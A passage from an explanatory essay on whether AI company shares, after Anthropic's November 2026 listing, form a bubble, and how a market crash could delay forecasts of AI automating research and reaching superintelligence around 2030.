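| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | about $1.75 trillion |

The wider market rose when Anthropic's shares opened, but the rise did not last. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows that day on worries about AI, and that Asian markets dropped by up to 4% the next morning. Nvidia had already lost nearly 40% of its market value since October, according to the journalist Thompson (2026), in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?*

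Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his personal conduct. In *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thought this mattered because Nvidia had been the industry's "bank", financing computing deals and investing in startups. The Wall Street Journal expected the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, to cut back on this. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, November 2026). His return removed one reason to expect less lending, but investors still had to decide whether the lending had been sensible.

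### The arguments about a bubble

A bubble exists when prices are far above anything that future profits could justify. Thompson gives three reasons for doubting that this is one:

- Share prices have roughly followed profits. The economist Jason Furman calculates that since the end of 2019 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has risen about 135% and its companies' earnings about 125%. The price of a dollar of earnings has therefore gone up by only about 4%.
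- Nvidia's shares cost less than 13 times its annual earnings. Several favourites of the dot-com bubble, which burst in 2000, cost several hundred times theirs.
- Customers want more chips than they can get. The price of renting an Nvidia H100 has risen more than 50% since December 2025. In the early 2000s, by contrast, more than 95% of the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies had laid was unused.

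In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Krugman (2026) prefers a different measure, the total value of US shares divided by GDP. At the end of September, this ratio was well above its dot-com peak, and AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500.

Krugman's figures and Furman's can both be right, because

share prices / GDP = (share prices / earnings) × (earnings / GDP)

If the first ratio on the right has hardly changed since 2019, the rise must come mostly from the second. Profits have grown much faster than the economy, and the argument over a bubble is about whether those profits will last.

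Cahn, who invests in young companies, argues in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) that spending on data centres has reached unsustainable levels, partly because so much of the money is circular. A chipmaker that finances its own customers, for example, gets some of its money back as sales. If Nvidia's customers cut back, its earnings would fall, and its shares would prove more expensive relative to its earnings than they had looked.

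Anthropic has the opposite problem, since most of the profits that would justify its price are still to come. Stan reports that its revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025. He also reports a loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. At the closing price, investors valued the company at 54 times its annualised first-half revenue. That annualised revenue was seven times the 2025 total, and another sevenfold rise would bring the multiple below eight. But Thompson mentions signs that revenue growth at the leading AI companies is slowing. In October the research firm New Constructs put Anthropic's value as low as $144 billion, less than a tenth of the valuation at which it sold its shares.

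Krugman's strongest argument is that AI companies may not keep the profits even if AI transforms the economy. Chinese companies give away models that do most of what the best ones can at a fraction of the cost. Marcus made a similar case in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published the same day as Patel's essay. He argued that companies using similar methods and data cannot keep a lead, so they end up in price wars. He also cited a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop.

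Marcus thinks the bubble has probably popped. Krugman thinks there was one, but says he is less confident than he was about the housing bubble 20 years ago. He also warns that the dot-com crash came in stages. The Nasdaq eventually fell 70%, after a first drop about as large as the recent fall in AI shares and then a pause. Thompson offers counterarguments, but doesn't find the case for a bubble hard to make. He worries about Huang's resignation, rising borrowing costs, slowing revenue and the election of politicians hostile to AI, all making one another worse. By the end of November, only the worry about Huang's resignation had gone away.

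### Why Patel and Krugman could both be right

Patel forecasts what AI will be able to do, whereas whether AI is a bubble depends on who profits from it and what investors paid. Suppose AI matches the best experts in every field in 2029, and several companies sell it for little more than it costs to run. Patel would be right and customers would benefit enormously, but people who bought AI shares at their 2026 peak could still lose most of their money. Similarly, the internet kept spreading after the dot-com crash.

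Superintelligence might even be bad for some of today's most valuable companies. Thompson raises the possibility that very capable AI could hurt Nvidia. Cahn says AI can now design chips. That could hurt Nvidia if it helps rivals catch up.

Cahn believes this is already happening, with shares falling while AI's abilities jump. A recent demonstration of AI doing hardware engineering reminded him of the first coding demonstration he saw in early 2024. He makes his living from startups, so he has an interest in people believing this. But the mathematics results don't depend on his account. Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after US shares hit their seven-month low.

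A recovery in AI shares would show that investors expect profits, not that the forecast is right. Those profits could come from coding assistants and office software even if AI never matches the best experts in every field.

### How a crash could delay the forecast

A crash could still affect Patel's dates, because AI companies pay for chips with investors' money. If borrowing becomes expensive and shareholders lose patience, the companies will build fewer data centres. In 2025 Patel thought computing power could not keep growing at its current rate beyond 2030, and a crash could bring that limit forward by several years.

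A rough estimate of the effect assumes, as before, that a normal year brought two doublings from more computing power and two from better methods. If progress stays at twice that pace, each year brings eight doublings, six of them now from methods. Patel's six years' worth of progress at the normal pace is 24 doublings.

| Growth in computing power | Doublings per year | Time for 24 doublings | Date reached |
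|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, as now | 8 | 3 years | November 2029 |
| Twofold a year | 7 | 3.4 years | April 2030 |
| None | 6 | 4 years | November 2030 |

If research does not speed up any further, even a partial cut in spending would delay superintelligence past Patel's 2030 date. The actual delay would be longer, because the cut would also leave fewer chips for the experiments needed to find better methods.

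A crash would matter less if AI had already automated AI research. In Patel's compressed year, new chips would supply only two of the 24 doublings, and the automated researchers could use the chips that companies already had. A crash would do the most damage in the next year or two, before automation is complete.

Several things would limit the damage. Chips keep working when their owner's shares fall, and if weaker companies gave up, the survivors could rent computing power more cheaply. Anthropic's share sale brought in about ten times the reported cost of developing the Claude 5.5 models. OpenAI is more exposed because it plans to sell shares in 2027, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, says demand for AI shares far exceeds supply.

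### Salvaggio on who benefits

Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom". He reports that Anthropic redacted METR's most useful evidence, and in the next sentence that Anthropic was about to sell shares, but he leaves readers to connect the two. METR's report appeared two weeks before the listing. Potential investors could read in it that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, but nobody could check the figures.

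This is a good reason for caution, but Salvaggio overstates it by saying Anthropic commissioned the report. METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions, though it depended on Anthropic for access.

Anthropic's motive to exaggerate its progress is a reason to check its claims, but they may still be true, and the company has motives to understate its progress too. Huamani notes that it devoted 93 pages of its share filing to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. Critics suspect that such warnings are also marketing, because Anthropic presents itself as the safe choice.

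It makes more sense to judge METR's findings by whether outsiders can check them than by motives. Its tests of public models provide some support for the speed-up, but its estimate of AI's share relies much more on redacted evidence, so it deserves more suspicion.

The same reasoning applies to Patel, who named the trading firm Jane Street and an AI agent, Grok Bot, as sponsors of his September podcast interview with Noam Brown. There is no sign that either sponsor influenced the essay. Patel has repeatedly said that AI cannot replace his video editor, which a company selling an AI office assistant would probably not want him to say.

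### Salvaggio on whether the loop would work

Salvaggio also compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl instead of clearer sound. He argues that improvement needs variety and something outside the loop to judge the results, but AI agents are usually many copies of one model, so they tend to settle on the same ideas.

He cites a study from the summer of 2026 that bears directly on Patel's first forecast. The study took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had AI agents design experiments to answer them, run the experiments and interpret the results. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they ignored feedback and carried on with approaches that had obviously failed.

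That is a serious problem for Patel, who expects persistence to make AI good at research, because persistence helps only if the researcher can tell when to give up. But the agents of that summer may be a poor guide to those of 2027, just as Claude's failure at the Riemann hypothesis in August was a poor guide to what AI could do in November. The microphone comparison also fits a sealed system better than a real AI company, where each new model has to predict unfamiliar text, pass tests and satisfy customers. Those outside checks keep the loop from relying only on its own output if they measure the right things, which Wu doubts.

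### What Williams thinks sceptics should concede

Williams's essay, published on 22 November, is about the wider debate. He cites Patel's podcast for both sides, linking to the interviews with Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano for the case that superintelligence is near and to one with Ege Erdil for doubts about that.

Williams leans towards what he calls responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving quickly and does not assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. But he or she doubts that the largest and fastest change in human history will arrive within a few years, partly because a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence.

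Williams asks sceptics to concede that none of their arguments is decisive, so governments and others should take seriously the chance that the forecasts are right. He also asks them to accept that their best arguments suggest slower self-improvement and a more uneven, less powerful superintelligence than believers expect, but not that AI is heading in a different direction. He adds that sceptics have a poor recent record. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

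Patel fitted this description in the spring of 2026, when he expected AI to do everything people can but thought it would take five to ten years. He later changed his mind only about the speed. A sceptic can therefore concede everything Williams asks and still think 2030 is much too early. The first concession matters more in practice, because even Erdil's estimate of a roughly 20% chance before 2029 is high enough to justify preparing for it.

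Salvaggio makes a stronger claim than Williams thinks the best arguments support. He accepts that training on verifiable tasks has produced real gains in coding and mathematics. But if a self-improvement loop does collapse into repetition, it will stall until people change how it works, rather than just reach superintelligence later.

### Does the date matter?

Smith thinks an intelligence explosion may not matter much, because AI should look godlike by 2040 with or without one. That view is reasonable for anyone asking whether AI will transform the world in their lifetime, but less helpful to people who have to act before 2030. A government with three years to write safety rules needs a different plan from one with thirteen. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027, which is sensible but much harder than planning for one date.

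The date matters a great deal to investors too. If they want a return of 10% a year, a dollar of profit in 2040 is worth less than 40% as much to them today as a dollar of profit in 2030. AI share prices that would be fair in 2026 if superintelligence arrived by 2030 could be a bubble if it arrived, and earned the same profits, ten years later.
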